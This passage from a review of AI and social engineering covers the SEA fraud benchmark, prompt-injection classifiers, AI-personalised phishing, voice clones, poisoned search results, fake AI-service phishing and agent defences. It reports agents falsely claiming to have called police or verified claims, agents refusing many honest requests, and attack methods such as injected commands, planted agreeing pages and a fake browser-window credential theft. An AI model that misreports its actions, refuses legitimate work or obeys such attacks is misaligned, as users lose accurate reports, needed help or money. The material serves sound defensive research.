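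Its main example is the restructuring email described earlier, which succeeded in 50% of tests. In those tests, the user asked the agent to check every source in the day's email that might bear on a process for new employees. This request made the malicious email look relevant and was more or less an instruction to read it closely. The 50% rate therefore applies to one message well matched to one request. OpenAI also reports that most attempts it sees to extract secrets from ChatGPT fail because the model refuses.

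These attacks are hard to filter out. Some companies put a classifier between the agent and the outside world to catch malicious text, but OpenAI finds that these classifiers usually miss fully developed attacks. Spotting such an attack is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary facts.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested whether two such classifiers, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, could tell the false claims of authority in their paired emails from the neutral versions. The classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers also built an automated attacker that kept adjusting the false context it gave an email assistant. It succeeded 96.7% of the time, while a fixed set of attacks on the same assistant had succeeded less than 1% of the time. A low success rate for fixed attacks is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe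 from an attacker who adapts.

### The SEA benchmark

The SEA benchmark, by He and colleagues, came closer to testing a whole fraud, from the first greeting to the theft. Its 320 tasks cover five scenarios in each of eight areas of life, with every scenario written at four levels of difficulty and in both Chinese and English. The areas include payments, shopping, work and travel, and in one the agent has its own allowance to spend. More than 30 simulated apps give the agent realistic tools and a detailed record of its user's life. The researchers spent about an hour writing each task, drawing on real fraud cases and advice from anti-fraud specialists.

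GPT-5.4 plays the attacker in every conversation. It follows a script but adapts to the replies, for example by switching from urgency to emotional appeals after a refusal, and it stops after five refusals in a row. Software checks which tools the agent used to determine whether the attack succeeded.

The four levels vary what the attacker knows and whether the agent can check it:

1. The attacker knows almost nothing about the user. If the agent calls the relative whom the attacker is impersonating, she answers and denies the story.
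2. The attacker knows basic facts, such as relatives' names. Checks still work.
3. The attacker knows details from medical or payment records. Relatives do not answer, and searches find nothing.
4. The attacker knows as much as at level three, and accomplices answer the agent's calls and messages and confirm the story.

The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against the 11 base models, with persuasion alone and with injected commands added.

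| Model | Chinese, persuasion | Chinese, commands added | English, persuasion | English, commands added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 72.5% |
| Opus-4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | 40.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi-2.5 | 36.2% | 66.2% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Gemini-3.1 | 52.5% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 27.5% |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 58.1% | 70.6% | 39.4% | 46.2% |
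| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 56.2% | 53.7% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 72.5% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 75.6% | 76.9% | 75.0% | 78.8% |
| Seed-2.0 | 79.4% | 85.6% | 94.4% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

Small gaps between models mean little, because success rates typically moved by about seven percentage points when the researchers repeated some of the tests. GPT-6 and GPT-5.4, for example, differ by two tasks out of 160 in the first column. Differences between languages are often much larger. Attacks set in the workplace succeeded 31.7% of the time in Chinese and 65.0% in English, but the researchers wrote the tasks separately for each language, so the scripts may account for part of that gap.

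The agents had standing instructions to verify suspicious requests through independent channels. In the Chinese tests, they checked an average of about 14.5% of the claims they could have checked. DeepSeek-v4 checked the most, at 31.6%, but attackers still succeeded against it three times out of four. In one English conversation at level four, it contacted all five available sources, but accomplices answered each time, and it sent $6,550 in six payments.

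The attackers' success rate rose sharply at level three, when the agent could no longer reach anyone. He and colleagues conclude that working verification channels are the main defence. They may well be right, but the attacker also gains detailed personal records at level three, so the tests do not separate the effects of the two changes. Most agents rarely checked anything even when they could, so the attacker's extra information probably explains some of the rise. Giving the attacker those records while leaving the channels open would help show how much.

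**Small first requests.** Attackers often began by asking for a small sum, such as a 50-yuan registration fee, and worked up to 3,000 yuan or more. The agents tended to judge each request separately without adding up the total. In one Chinese conversation, GLM-5 made six payments, rising from 50 to 5,000 yuan, to an attacker posing as the user's mother. When the attacker sent a link for paying the hospital deposit, the agent avoided the link and sent the money directly to the attacker. It had apparently learned to be wary of unfamiliar web pages, but it still trusted the attacker's claim to be the user's mother.

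Injected commands sometimes interfered with this slow approach. Against Qwen3-8B in Chinese, they slightly raised the success rate, but the average loss fell from 3,536 yuan to 891 because the blunt commands ended the escalation early.

Agents also claimed to have done things they had not, such as calling the police. In the 160 Chinese tasks with persuasion alone, a language model acting as judge counted 54 such claims from GPT-6, 195 from Opus-4.6 and 287 from Gemini-3.1. These counts include false claims to have sent money, which may accidentally save the user from a loss. False claims to have checked something are more dangerous, because the user may rely on them. The judge agreed fairly well with human annotators, but it seems to have missed some cases. For example, it found no false claims in the GLM-5 conversation, where the agent, writing as the son, said it had reached the hospital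 and was looking for a parking space.

An agent can also resist fraud by refusing nearly everyone, so He and colleagues tried legitimate requests from real contacts that every check would confirm. In Chinese, GPT-5.4 refused 45.0% of them and completed only 27.5%, so some of its resistance to fraud is just reluctance to act. Seed-2.0 completed all of them without checking any. He and colleagues did not report this test for GPT-6, so its low rate is harder to interpret.

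The benchmark's simulated apps lack delays, limits on repeated attempts and multi-factor authentication, any of which might stop a real payment. All the conversations are in text, so the benchmark doesn't test cloned voices. A single model played the attacker, so the results depend on that model's style, and GPT-5.4 was partly defending against itself. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested, including Opus-4.6 and Gemini-3.1, and extra safety instructions and further training each changed the results considerably.

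A skilled human fraudster might do better than the AI attacker. Scripts written by the researchers succeeded against Qwen3-8B 84.3% of the time, while the best set written by language models succeeded only 31.3% of the time. Agents did better in *ScamWorld* (2026), a benchmark of scam websites, where 25% of the English-language sites and 15–22% of the sites in other languages deceived them. This may be partly because a website cannot adapt to each refusal as SEA's attacker does, but the two benchmarks differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference in results to that alone.

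### How agents compare with people

People and AI agents share many weaknesses. Both give more after a small first request, and both sometimes "verify" a requester by asking the requester. The Clorox transcripts suggest that clerks with a written procedure can skip a check, much as the agents in SEA did.

It is harder to tell whether people or AI agents are easier to fool. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) cites studies in which people fell for roughly 9% to 20% of simulated phishing, and reports that email agents failed more than 97% of the time. But the researchers had tuned the agents' standing instructions to make them fail, while the people were presumably working as usual.

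A better comparison gives people and agents the same tasks. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) did this with dark patterns, which are web designs that steer visitors into choices they did not intend, such as a pre-ticked box for an expensive extra. The designs worked on most of the agents in over 70% of tasks and on people in 31%. The gap was widest for social proof, such as notices that many others are viewing an item, which worked on people 17.7% of the time and on agents 60% to 94% of the time. Dark patterns manipulate through a page's design, without an impostor, so these results are only a rough guide to social engineering.

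The design of Cuvin and colleagues' test may explain part of the gap. They had an agent try most of the pages and used its results to make the designs harder, so the pages were partly aimed at agents. But agents also did much worse than people on the 100 examples taken from real websites, so this cannot be the whole explanation. People may also do better because they know such designs well. *SusBench* (2025) added dark patterns to real websites, and 25 of the 29 human participants thought they were part of the original sites because they resembled what shopping sites normally show.

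It is unclear whether greater capability alone will make agents better at resisting social engineering. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist it better than a person. But among the models of 2025, Cuvin and colleagues found that larger ones and those that reasoned for longer fell for dark patterns more often. GPT-6's result on SEA fits OpenAI's view better, subject to the reservation about honest requests.

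Agents differ most from people in how they respond to injected commands. A clerk who reads "ignore your safety rules and transfer the money" in a sad story about a hospital will probably become suspicious of the whole story. Adding such commands had a similar effect on Opus-4.6 in both languages, but it made GPT-5.4 much easier to trick into transferring money.

He and colleagues conclude that resistance to persuasion and resistance to injected commands are independent abilities, which is a little too strong. The models that did worst against persuasion alone mostly did worst against persuasion with commands too, and in the Chinese tests the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.83. Some correlation is inevitable, because the attacks with commands also contain the persuasion. But among the more resistant models, resistance to one kind of attack is a poor guide to resistance to the other.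 In the Chinese tests, attackers using persuasion alone succeeded against GLM-5 more than three times as often as against GPT-5.4, but when they added commands, they succeeded more often against GPT-5.4.

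## How AI is used to deceive people

Language models are also useful for deceiving people. An attacker can use a model to write emails, copy a voice or keep a conversation going. He can plant a false claim where the victim's AI assistant will find it and pass it on. Or he can pose as an AI company and ask the victim to log in. In each case, a signal that once helped the victim tell true messages from false ones is now less reliable.

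### Phishing emails written for one person

People used to be able to recognize phishing emails by their clumsy writing or obviously generic content. A message that mentioned the recipient's own project was more believable, partly because someone had evidently spent time on it. With a language model, an attacker can research the recipient and write a fluent message with almost no time or money.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026), a field experiment at TU Braunschweig, a German university with 7,741 employees. The researchers sent the staff phishing emails as part of the university's regular security training. Anyone who clicked the link reached a harmless page that explained the exercise.

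Their program personalised each email by searching the web for the employee's address and downloading the top five results. Language models then condensed the results into a short profile, picked a plausible sender from a list of invented ones, and wrote a message to suit, such as a conference invitation. The models were small open ones running on a single graphics card, so a criminal could copy the method without depending on a company that could ban him.

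For comparison, a researcher with phishing expertise wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Other employees received a generic message, either a password-reset notice written by people or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

| Email | Delivered | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a human | 99 | 24.2% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 10.0% |
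| Generic, written by humans | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |

The two generic emails did about equally well, so AI writing added little on its own. Personalisation helped, but probably by less than Czybik and colleagues conclude when they say it almost tripled the click rate. The program could only personalise emails to people with public information online, while most of the generic emails went to people without any. The researchers also sent generic emails to six control groups, each of roughly 100 people who did have public information, and the click rates in those groups averaged just under 6%. Compared with those groups, AI personalisation raised clicks by about 70%. The emails also differed in topic, which may account for some of the remaining gap.

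Giving the program more information did not help. Employees with the longest profiles clicked 6.3% of the time, against more than 12% for the rest. When the models had a lot of material, they tended to paraphrase it in general terms, so the emails contained fewer of the specific details that make a message convincing.

Most of the study's other limitations suggest that a real attacker would do better. The university had trained its staff and warned them that an exercise was coming. Commercial models also produced better profiles in a small trial. The researchers did put their server on the spam filter's safe list, but this probably made little difference, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails in a test.

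In a smaller experiment, AI matched human experts. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports click rates of 54% for emails by experts, 54% for fully automated ones, 56% for AI with human help and 12% for a control group. But the 101 participants were split into four groups of about 25, too few to rule out a sizeable gap between experts and AI. Both experiments counted clicks, and many people who click a link stop before typing a password.

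Readers still seem to take personalisation as a sign that a message is honest. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated 35 emails that a language model had written from social media data. The more personalised an email seemed, the less suspicious they found it (a correlation of −0.49).

Models can also build the fake website that a phishing email links to. In *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, GPT-5 took about seven minutes to produce one of the closest copies of a real website from a picture of it. The researchers used a pretext, telling each model that the request came from an instructor teaching an undergraduate security course. No model refused, but many never produced a working site.

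### Cloned voices and faces

Families and colleagues authenticate each other by voice on the telephone, though they rarely think of it that way. Commercial services can now copy a voice from a short recording. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls that used a copy of President Biden's voice to tell them not to vote in the primary. A magician made the audio for $150, using a service that cost as little as $5 a month.

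Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used the same service to clone the voices of 220 Americans from two recorded answers each. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without mentioning AI. When one clip was real and the other was that speaker's clone, the typical listener answered "same person" 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for clips of two people with similar voices.

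Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and had to decide whether it was real. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They did better with longer clips, and the clips averaged only about five seconds, so a clone might be easier to detect in a long phone call. But these listeners knew that some of the voices were fake, and a father who hears what sounds like his daughter crying has had no such warning.

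*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025) tested only voices that were unfamiliar to the listeners. It notes that people have detailed and robust memories of how their partners and close friends sound, so a clone that fools a stranger may not fool a spouse. The results therefore apply most directly to people like a help desk clerk who may barely know the finance director's voice.

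A scam caller who claims to be from the bank only needs to sound human, not like a specific person. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) wrote four short scam scripts and had two people and two generic AI voices read them, calmly and urgently. The 22 participants labelled the 16 clips correctly 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They relied heavily on pauses, "um"s and signs of emotion, but the scripts included the same hesitations for every reader. The low score may partly reflect these four voices, since people who read an "um" from a script can sound artificial, but it is still good evidence that hesitation no longer indicates a human caller.

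The evidence on faces is more mixed. In the studies that Barrington and colleagues review, people could not tell AI-generated portraits from photographs. With videos of people talking, results ranged from slightly better than guessing to at least 80% correct for political speeches. These videos were recorded, so the results are a weak guide to how often an impostor would succeed on a live video call. A live fake may be easier to spot because the face has to respond to the conversation as it happens and the victim can ask something unexpected, but the victim also has less time to think and cannot replay a suspicious moment.

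### Automated conversations and scam compounds

In romance-baiting, a scammer courts the victim online for weeks and eventually recommends a fake investment. A month of daily messages can seem like good evidence of sincerity, because writing them takes a person a lot of time. According to *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), these operations still depend on trafficked or coerced workers in guarded compounds, who each manage dozens of conversations at once.

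The same paper reports an experiment in which people chatted for seven days with either a human operator or an AI agent posing as one. Participants trusted the AI agent more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human operators. The result suggests that regular warm, attentive messages are no longer evidence that a person is spending time on them. However, a week is short for this kind of fraud, and carrying out a task in an experiment is very different from sending one's savings to a stranger.

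OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (31 July 2026) reports that the company banned a network of ChatGPT accounts probably based in or near Poipet, Cambodia. OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp. The network ran investment, romance and gambling scams, and some members impersonated the police and demanded fines for invented crimes.

OpenAI divides the scammers' work into a "ping", a "zing" and a "sting". For the ping, or first contact, they used ChatGPT to write and translate messages and to research dating profiles for their false identities. For the zing, they tried to stir up emotion with romantic language, promises of risk-free returns or a bonus that was about to expire. For the sting, they told victims to pay a deposit, activation fee or fine and to send a screenshot as proof. They also used ChatGPT to make images of forged passports, legal notices and trading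 screens.

Some of the users had ChatGPT keep records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines, or write advertisements that promised recruits flights and visas. OpenAI notes that the people typing the scam messages may themselves have been victims of trafficking. OpenAI estimates from the scammers' conversations that they may have interacted with hundreds of targets. The conversations mentioned individual losses of thousands of dollars, which OpenAI could not verify.

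In Poipet, then, people ran the fraud and used the model for translation, forgery and office work. This fits OpenAI's earlier observation, in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), that the offenders it banned were adding AI to their existing ways of working rather than inventing new ones. OpenAI did find a fake dating agency, aimed at young men in Indonesia, that combined hand-typed prompts with an automated chatbot, but *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) calls that combination unusual. OpenAI can only observe its own service, however, so it would not notice a gang that ran an open model on its own computers. A gang that had automated everything would have good reason to do so.

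### When the victim's own assistant passes on the message

People who search the web see a list of pages and can judge who wrote them, but an AI assistant gives them an answer. An attacker can therefore publish false pages for an assistant to find and repeat as its own recommendation, without ever contacting the victim. Summaries of documents and emails carry the same risk, because "the sender claims that the supplier has a new bank account" can easily become "the supplier has a new bank account". Unlike the agents that sent money to fraudsters, the assistant in these cases misinforms the user, who then takes the harmful action.

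Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, measured how often this works. They gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced up to three of the ten search results with pages promoting a particular product or service. An attack succeeded if the model recommended it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 31.4% of cases, and the average was 13.4%. The kind of page mattered as much as the model:

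| What the attacker planted | Average success, 13 models | Success against Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text instructing the assistant | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden text that reads like evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A search preview making a claim that the page itself does not | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page imitating an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages of different types that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
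| A fake institution's page, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 65.9% |

Commands to the assistant almost never worked. The successful pages contained no instructions, only the kind of evidence a careful person looks for. In a further test on Gemini 3 Flash, three agreeing pages succeeded 77% of the time and a single page 39%, while repeating the same institutional page made almost no difference. The model apparently gave weight to agreement between different sources, which is sensible when the sources are independent, but in this case one attacker would have written all of them.

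Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker's pages were already in the search results, so their figures do not measure how often users encounter such pages. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the tested models, also wrote the planted pages and graded the answers, though Claude Opus 4.7 reached the same verdicts when it regraded a sample.

Even when the chain of citations failed to win a recommendation, it moved the answer noticeably towards the attacker's claim in 15% of cases. Asking the assistant to check its own answer would not help much. On questions about consumer technology, models gave their own corrupted answers an average credibility score of 0.61 out of 1, while an outside grader gave the same answers 0.30.

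Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a perfect score, but it also rejected genuine software, much as GPT-5.4 refused many honest requests in the study by He and colleagues. Chen and colleagues asked Claude about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real open-source agent, without planting any false pages. In eight of ten cases it denied that OpenClaw, or a suitable add-on for it, was genuine. GPT-5.4-mini answered those questions sensibly, but when the researchers planted three pages about add-ons that did not exist, it gave the user a command to install them in all ten cases.

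Attackers already plant material of this kind. *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, by the security company Netcraft, describes a malicious programming interface whose name suggested the Solana blockchain. Its creator promoted it through tutorials, forum answers and dozens of code repositories. The fake developers behind the repositories had profile pictures, biographies and a credible history of work. Netcraft believes the attacker designed these accounts for AI systems to pick up. Programmers have long judged unfamiliar code partly by whether other people seem to use it, and one person can now fake a community of users fairly easily.

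### Fake AI services

Many people have only recently started using AI products and may not know what a genuine message from one looks like. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (June 2026) described fake ChatGPT billing emails that threatened to downgrade recipients to a free plan unless they updated their payment method within seven days. The button in the email redirected through several legitimate websites before reaching the attacker's page, so the link's first address could look trustworthy.

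A more elaborate campaign used fake advertising tools for ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other AI products. The Hacker News' *Fake ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude Ad Portals Capture Credentials and MFA Codes* (2026) explains how it worked, based on research by the security company Island:

1. The victim, probably after receiving a fake invitation by email, visits a site that offers to manage her advertising, and presses a button marked "Connect".
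2. The page draws a picture of a second browser window. Its address bar shows Google's real login address, while the address bar of the actual browser still shows the attacker's.
3. The victim types her password into the picture, and the attacker immediately tries it on the real site.
4. A human operator watches what happens and chooses what the victim sees next, such as a request for a texted code or a prompt to approve the login on her phone. He can also reject a code and ask for another.

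The usual advice is to check the address before typing a password. Ellison expected most people not to bother, but this attack also fools some of those who do, because the address they check is only a drawing. Multi-factor authentication codes do not help either, since the victim hands them over while they are still valid.

The attackers also made use of recent news. One of their sites, which appeared on 16 September 2026, offered to manage advertising on Muse, an AI agent that Meta had launched a little over a week earlier.

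Checking the address bar does not always expose a deceptive page. ChatGPT lets users publish a conversation as a page on the ChatGPT website. According to *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026), an alert from Azerbaijan's computer emergency response team, attackers bought Google advertisements that led to such a page. Instead of a conversation, it displayed a notice that the web version of ChatGPT was unavailable because of heavy traffic, and urged visitors to download a desktop app. The address was genuine, but it showed only whose website this was, not that an attacker had written the page.

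Trend Micro, another security company, found attackers abusing Claude's shared conversations in a similar advertising campaign. Anthropic then banned the accounts and disabled the pages. Fake apps can gain the same false credibility from being listed in an app store. Mimecast tracked more than 35,000 phishing attempts in April 2026 that promoted fake Gemini and ChatGPT advertising apps, some of which were in Apple's App Store. The apps collected the Facebook logins of people who manage companies' social media accounts.

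The AI product was only the bait in these schemes, so none of them needed AI to work. In its report on a fake advertisement for Claude plugins, 404 Media noted that hackers imitate whatever is popular, including films and video games just before their release. Fake AI services will probably become less common when something else is popular, and the drawn-on browser window will work equally well with the new bait.

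### How much fraud involves AI

Official figures show that fraud is growing, but they do not separate out AI's share. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, up from 2.6 million reports and just over $12 billion in 2024. Investment scams accounted for $7.9 billion of the 2025 losses. Impostor scams, in which the criminal poses as someone the victim trusts, were reported most often, with more than a million reports and $3.5 billion in losses. According to the FTC, impostor losses have nearly tripled since 2020, a period that began well before ChatGPT existed.

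The FBI first tried to count AI separately in its report on internet crime in 2025. It received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million (SecureWorld, 2026). Those losses were about 4% of the $20.9 billion lost across all complaints. The count includes cloned voices in calls about a relative in distress and deepfakes in investment schemes, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans.

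The FBI said the true total could be higher, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Victims who don't recognise a cloned voice won't report one, and nobody can tell from a well-written email whether a model wrote it. The total could also be too high. If complaints qualify because they mention AI, it may include people who lost money to a "guaranteed AI trading system" that contained no AI. The 4% is therefore a rough indication at best.

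Plenty of fraud succeeds with very simple methods. Reports of scammers posing as the government rose 40% in 2025, partly because of text messages about unpaid road tolls, according to the FTC (2026). Such a text needs no personal details, because many recipients will have driven on a toll road recently. Some of the costliest impostor scams start with a fake security alert from a bank. The alert frightens people into moving their money to "protect" it, and better writing would hardly make it more effective.

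The Braunschweig experiment also gives sceptics some support. AI's generic emails did no better than the human ones, and its personalised emails did much worse than those a researcher spent seven minutes each writing. But the difference in cost was far larger. Each AI email cost about three cents and took 45 seconds of computing. If one click in a hundred led to a theft, then at the experiment's click rates, each theft would require about $30 of AI emails or about 48 hours of skilled work writing emails by hand. Few criminals would work 48 hours to rob someone with $500 in the bank, but spending $30 would leave a good profit. Cheap personalisation may therefore matter most for people who previously had too little money to justify a skilled fraudster's time.

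## Teaching people and models to recognise manipulation

Companies mostly respond to phishing by teaching employees to spot it. Developers of AI agents do something similar when they add warnings to an agent's instructions, train it against simulated fraudsters or filter what it reads. These measures are meant to improve the recipient's judgement, so their value depends on how much it improves and how often an attacker can test it.

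### Phishing training for employees

Many employers require an annual security course. Many also use embedded training, in which they send staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial of embedded training among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a medical centre. Over eight months in 2023, each employee received one fake phishing email a month, from a set of ten. The centre randomly assigned the employees to five groups. In four of the groups, employees who clicked got a lesson, which was either a static page or an interactive exercise. The lesson covered either phishing in general or the email they had just clicked on. Employees in the fifth group who clicked saw only an error page.

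The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group, whose click rate averaged about 13.8% across the ten emails. A typical email to 1,000 people would therefore get roughly 138 clicks without training and 121 with it. The choice of email mattered much more, with 1.8% of recipients clicking on a message about their Outlook password and 30.8% on one about vacation policy.

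The annual course made no detectable difference. Employees who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had not taken it for over a year.

One likely reason is that people barely looked at the embedded lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and only 24% were completed. In the laboratory studies that made training look effective, volunteers sometimes spent 15 minutes on it. Employees who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who left one unfinished. Ho and colleagues suspect that the lesson itself helped. If the difference arose only because conscientious people are more likely to finish, people who finished a static page would probably also have done better than people who closed it, but they did not.

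Training can backfire. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) followed about 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and showed half of them a voluntary training page if they clicked on a phishing email. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more, compared with 647 in the other half. In a smaller follow-up that Ho and colleagues review, training helped slightly, but no more than an email warning of consequences for failing again. The benefit may therefore come mostly from being reminded that phishing exists.

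*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) lists a 2017 field experiment with 355 university students and staff, in which mindfulness training reduced susceptibility more than teaching rules did. The experiment was small, but pausing before acting may be easier to learn than a list of warning signs that attackers keep changing.

All these trials concern email, so they provide little evidence about teaching a help desk clerk to hang up and call the number on file, which doesn't require him to recognise a liar.

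### Warnings in an agent's instructions

He and colleagues tried two equivalents for AI agents on SEA, their benchmark of simulated frauds. One was a safety prompt, which adds rules to the agent's standing instructions, and the other was further training. The table gives their results on the Chinese tasks.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded | With injected commands | False claims of having acted | Honest requests refused | Honest requests completed after a check |
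|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 64 | 45.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.4 with safety prompt | 0.6% | 45.0% | 52 | 55.0% | 27.5% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 56.2% | 187 | 0% | 10.0% |
| GLM-5 with safety prompt | 36.9% | 50.0% | 221 | 10.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% | 120 | 0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 38.8% | 51.3% | 37 | 5.0% | 77.5% |

The safety prompt's five rules required the agent to verify a requester through an independent channel before sending money, look up a web address before opening it, confirm claims with people in the user's address book, never enter passwords on outside pages, and put verification ahead of urgency. The original instructions already required the agent to verify suspicious requests, so the new rules mostly made that requirement more specific.

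In Chinese, the prompt worked well for GPT-5.4 against persuasion alone, with only one attack in 160 succeeding. When the attacker added injected commands, 45.0% succeeded. The prompt was weaker in English, where it cut the success rate of persuasion from 43.1% to 16.3% but hardly affected attacks with commands (72.5% without it and 70.6% with it). Testing only persuasion in Chinese would therefore have overstated how well the prompt protects the model.

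With the safety prompt, GLM-5 checked about twice the share of the attacker's claims, but it also more often said it had done things it hadn't. He et al. interpret this as the model sounding safe instead of using its tools. GLM-5's false claims in English barely changed (130 and 131), and GPT-5.4's fell in Chinese, so the effect is not universal. Still, it means that developers should judge a safety prompt by the agent's tool records rather than by how careful the agent sounds.

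The safety prompt also made GPT-5.4 refuse more honest requests, 55.0% compared with 45.0% without it, though each figure comes from only 40 requests, so the difference is four requests. It completed 27.5% either way, but with the prompt it checked every one of those first. GLM-5 benefited much more from the same rules. Without them it completed every request, mostly unchecked, and with them it checked and completed 82.5%. A user whose assistant refuses half of her family's genuine requests will probably loosen its rules or stop using it, so GPT-5.4's near-perfect score may not last in practice.

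### Training against a simulated attacker

Qwen3-8B, the small open model that did worst against persuasion in Chinese, improved through practice. He and colleagues call their method META-SEA. It repeats four steps:

1. GPT-5.4 plays a fraudster against Qwen3-8B, using fraud scripts that it wrote itself. It starts with 48.
2. Software scores what Qwen3-8B does on each turn of the conversation.
3. GPT-5.4 gets an analysis of the conversation, rewrites the script to make it more effective, and adds what it has learned to a set of notes for later attacks.
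4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts Qwen3-8B to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

The attacker therefore improves along with the defender, although only its scripts and notes change and not the model behind them.

The score for turn t is

r(t) = Σ r_tool(a) + r_resist

where the sum covers each tool call a that the agent makes on that turn. Calling a relative or searching for a hospital earns points. Sending money, fetching a password or submitting a form loses points, and more serious actions lose more. The second term is a bonus for holding out under pressure. At the end of the conversation, the agent gains 1 point if the attack failed and loses 0.5 if it succeeded. The researchers also included two honest conversations for every three attacks and rewarded the agent for completing honest requests, so that it could not do best by refusing everything.

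Scoring every turn is meant to teach the agent to check claims. If the score came only at the end, an agent that refused a fraudster without calling anyone would score the same as one that called the user's mother first. In a smaller test of 40 tasks, scoring only at the end reduced the share of claims the agent checked from 25.2% to 14.2%. The attack success rate rose from 40.0% to 47.5%, a difference of only three attacks. When the attacker's scripts and notes stayed fixed during training, attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time, which is better evidence that training against an improving attacker helps.

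On the full set of Chinese tasks, training cut the attackers' success rate from 84.3% to 38.8%, close to the 35.0% for Opus-4.6, a far more capable model. The average loss fell from 3,536 yuan to 562. The model also made fewer false claims of having acted, even though the training didn't score them. It still refused only 5.0% of honest requests, and its scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed.

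The main reason for doubt is that GPT-5.4 played the attacker in both the training and the test. The training excluded the benchmark's 320 tasks, but Qwen3-8B still practised against the same attacker in the same simulated apps, so it may partly have learned GPT-5.4's habits. A test with a different model as the attacker, or better still a human fraudster, would show how much of the improvement is general.

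### Filters

Filters, the classifiers mentioned earlier, examine text before the agent acts on it. OpenAI finds that they usually miss fully developed attacks, because the text alone often cannot show whether a claim is true. A filter that blocked every email claiming that the department head had approved a refund would block the honest ones too. Looking up the approval in the company's records would be closer to auditing than filtering.

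Injected commands are easier for filters to detect, because commands to an AI agent are out of place in most documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests with and without filters on what the agent reads. Gray Swan, a security company, trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Claude Opus 5, the filters reduced the share of successful attempts from 90.9% to 18.2%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real conditions, since the attacker had practised on the same scenarios.

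Anthropic also uses a second filter, which examines the actions an agent is about to take. Without the filters, 2.6% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded across 110 web-browsing scenarios. With both on, none did. But the testers had developed these attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and allowed only ten attempts per scenario. The result doesn't show what would happen if an attacker studied the filters and adapted to them.

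Filters can also interfere with each other. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, a filter meant to prevent cybercrime sent about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to the older Opus 4.8. Every successful attack was against a response from Opus 4.8, while Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests without a failure.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

Many defences look better in their first tests than later on because those tests use fixed attacks, while later attackers adapt to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks (users' attempts to get forbidden answers from a model) and prompt injections. The defences included specially worded prompts and training on known attacks. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks got through. But when people and automated methods adapted the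 attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

The researchers deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken rather than how much computing power that would take. An ordinary criminal would do worse, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks on their email assistant.

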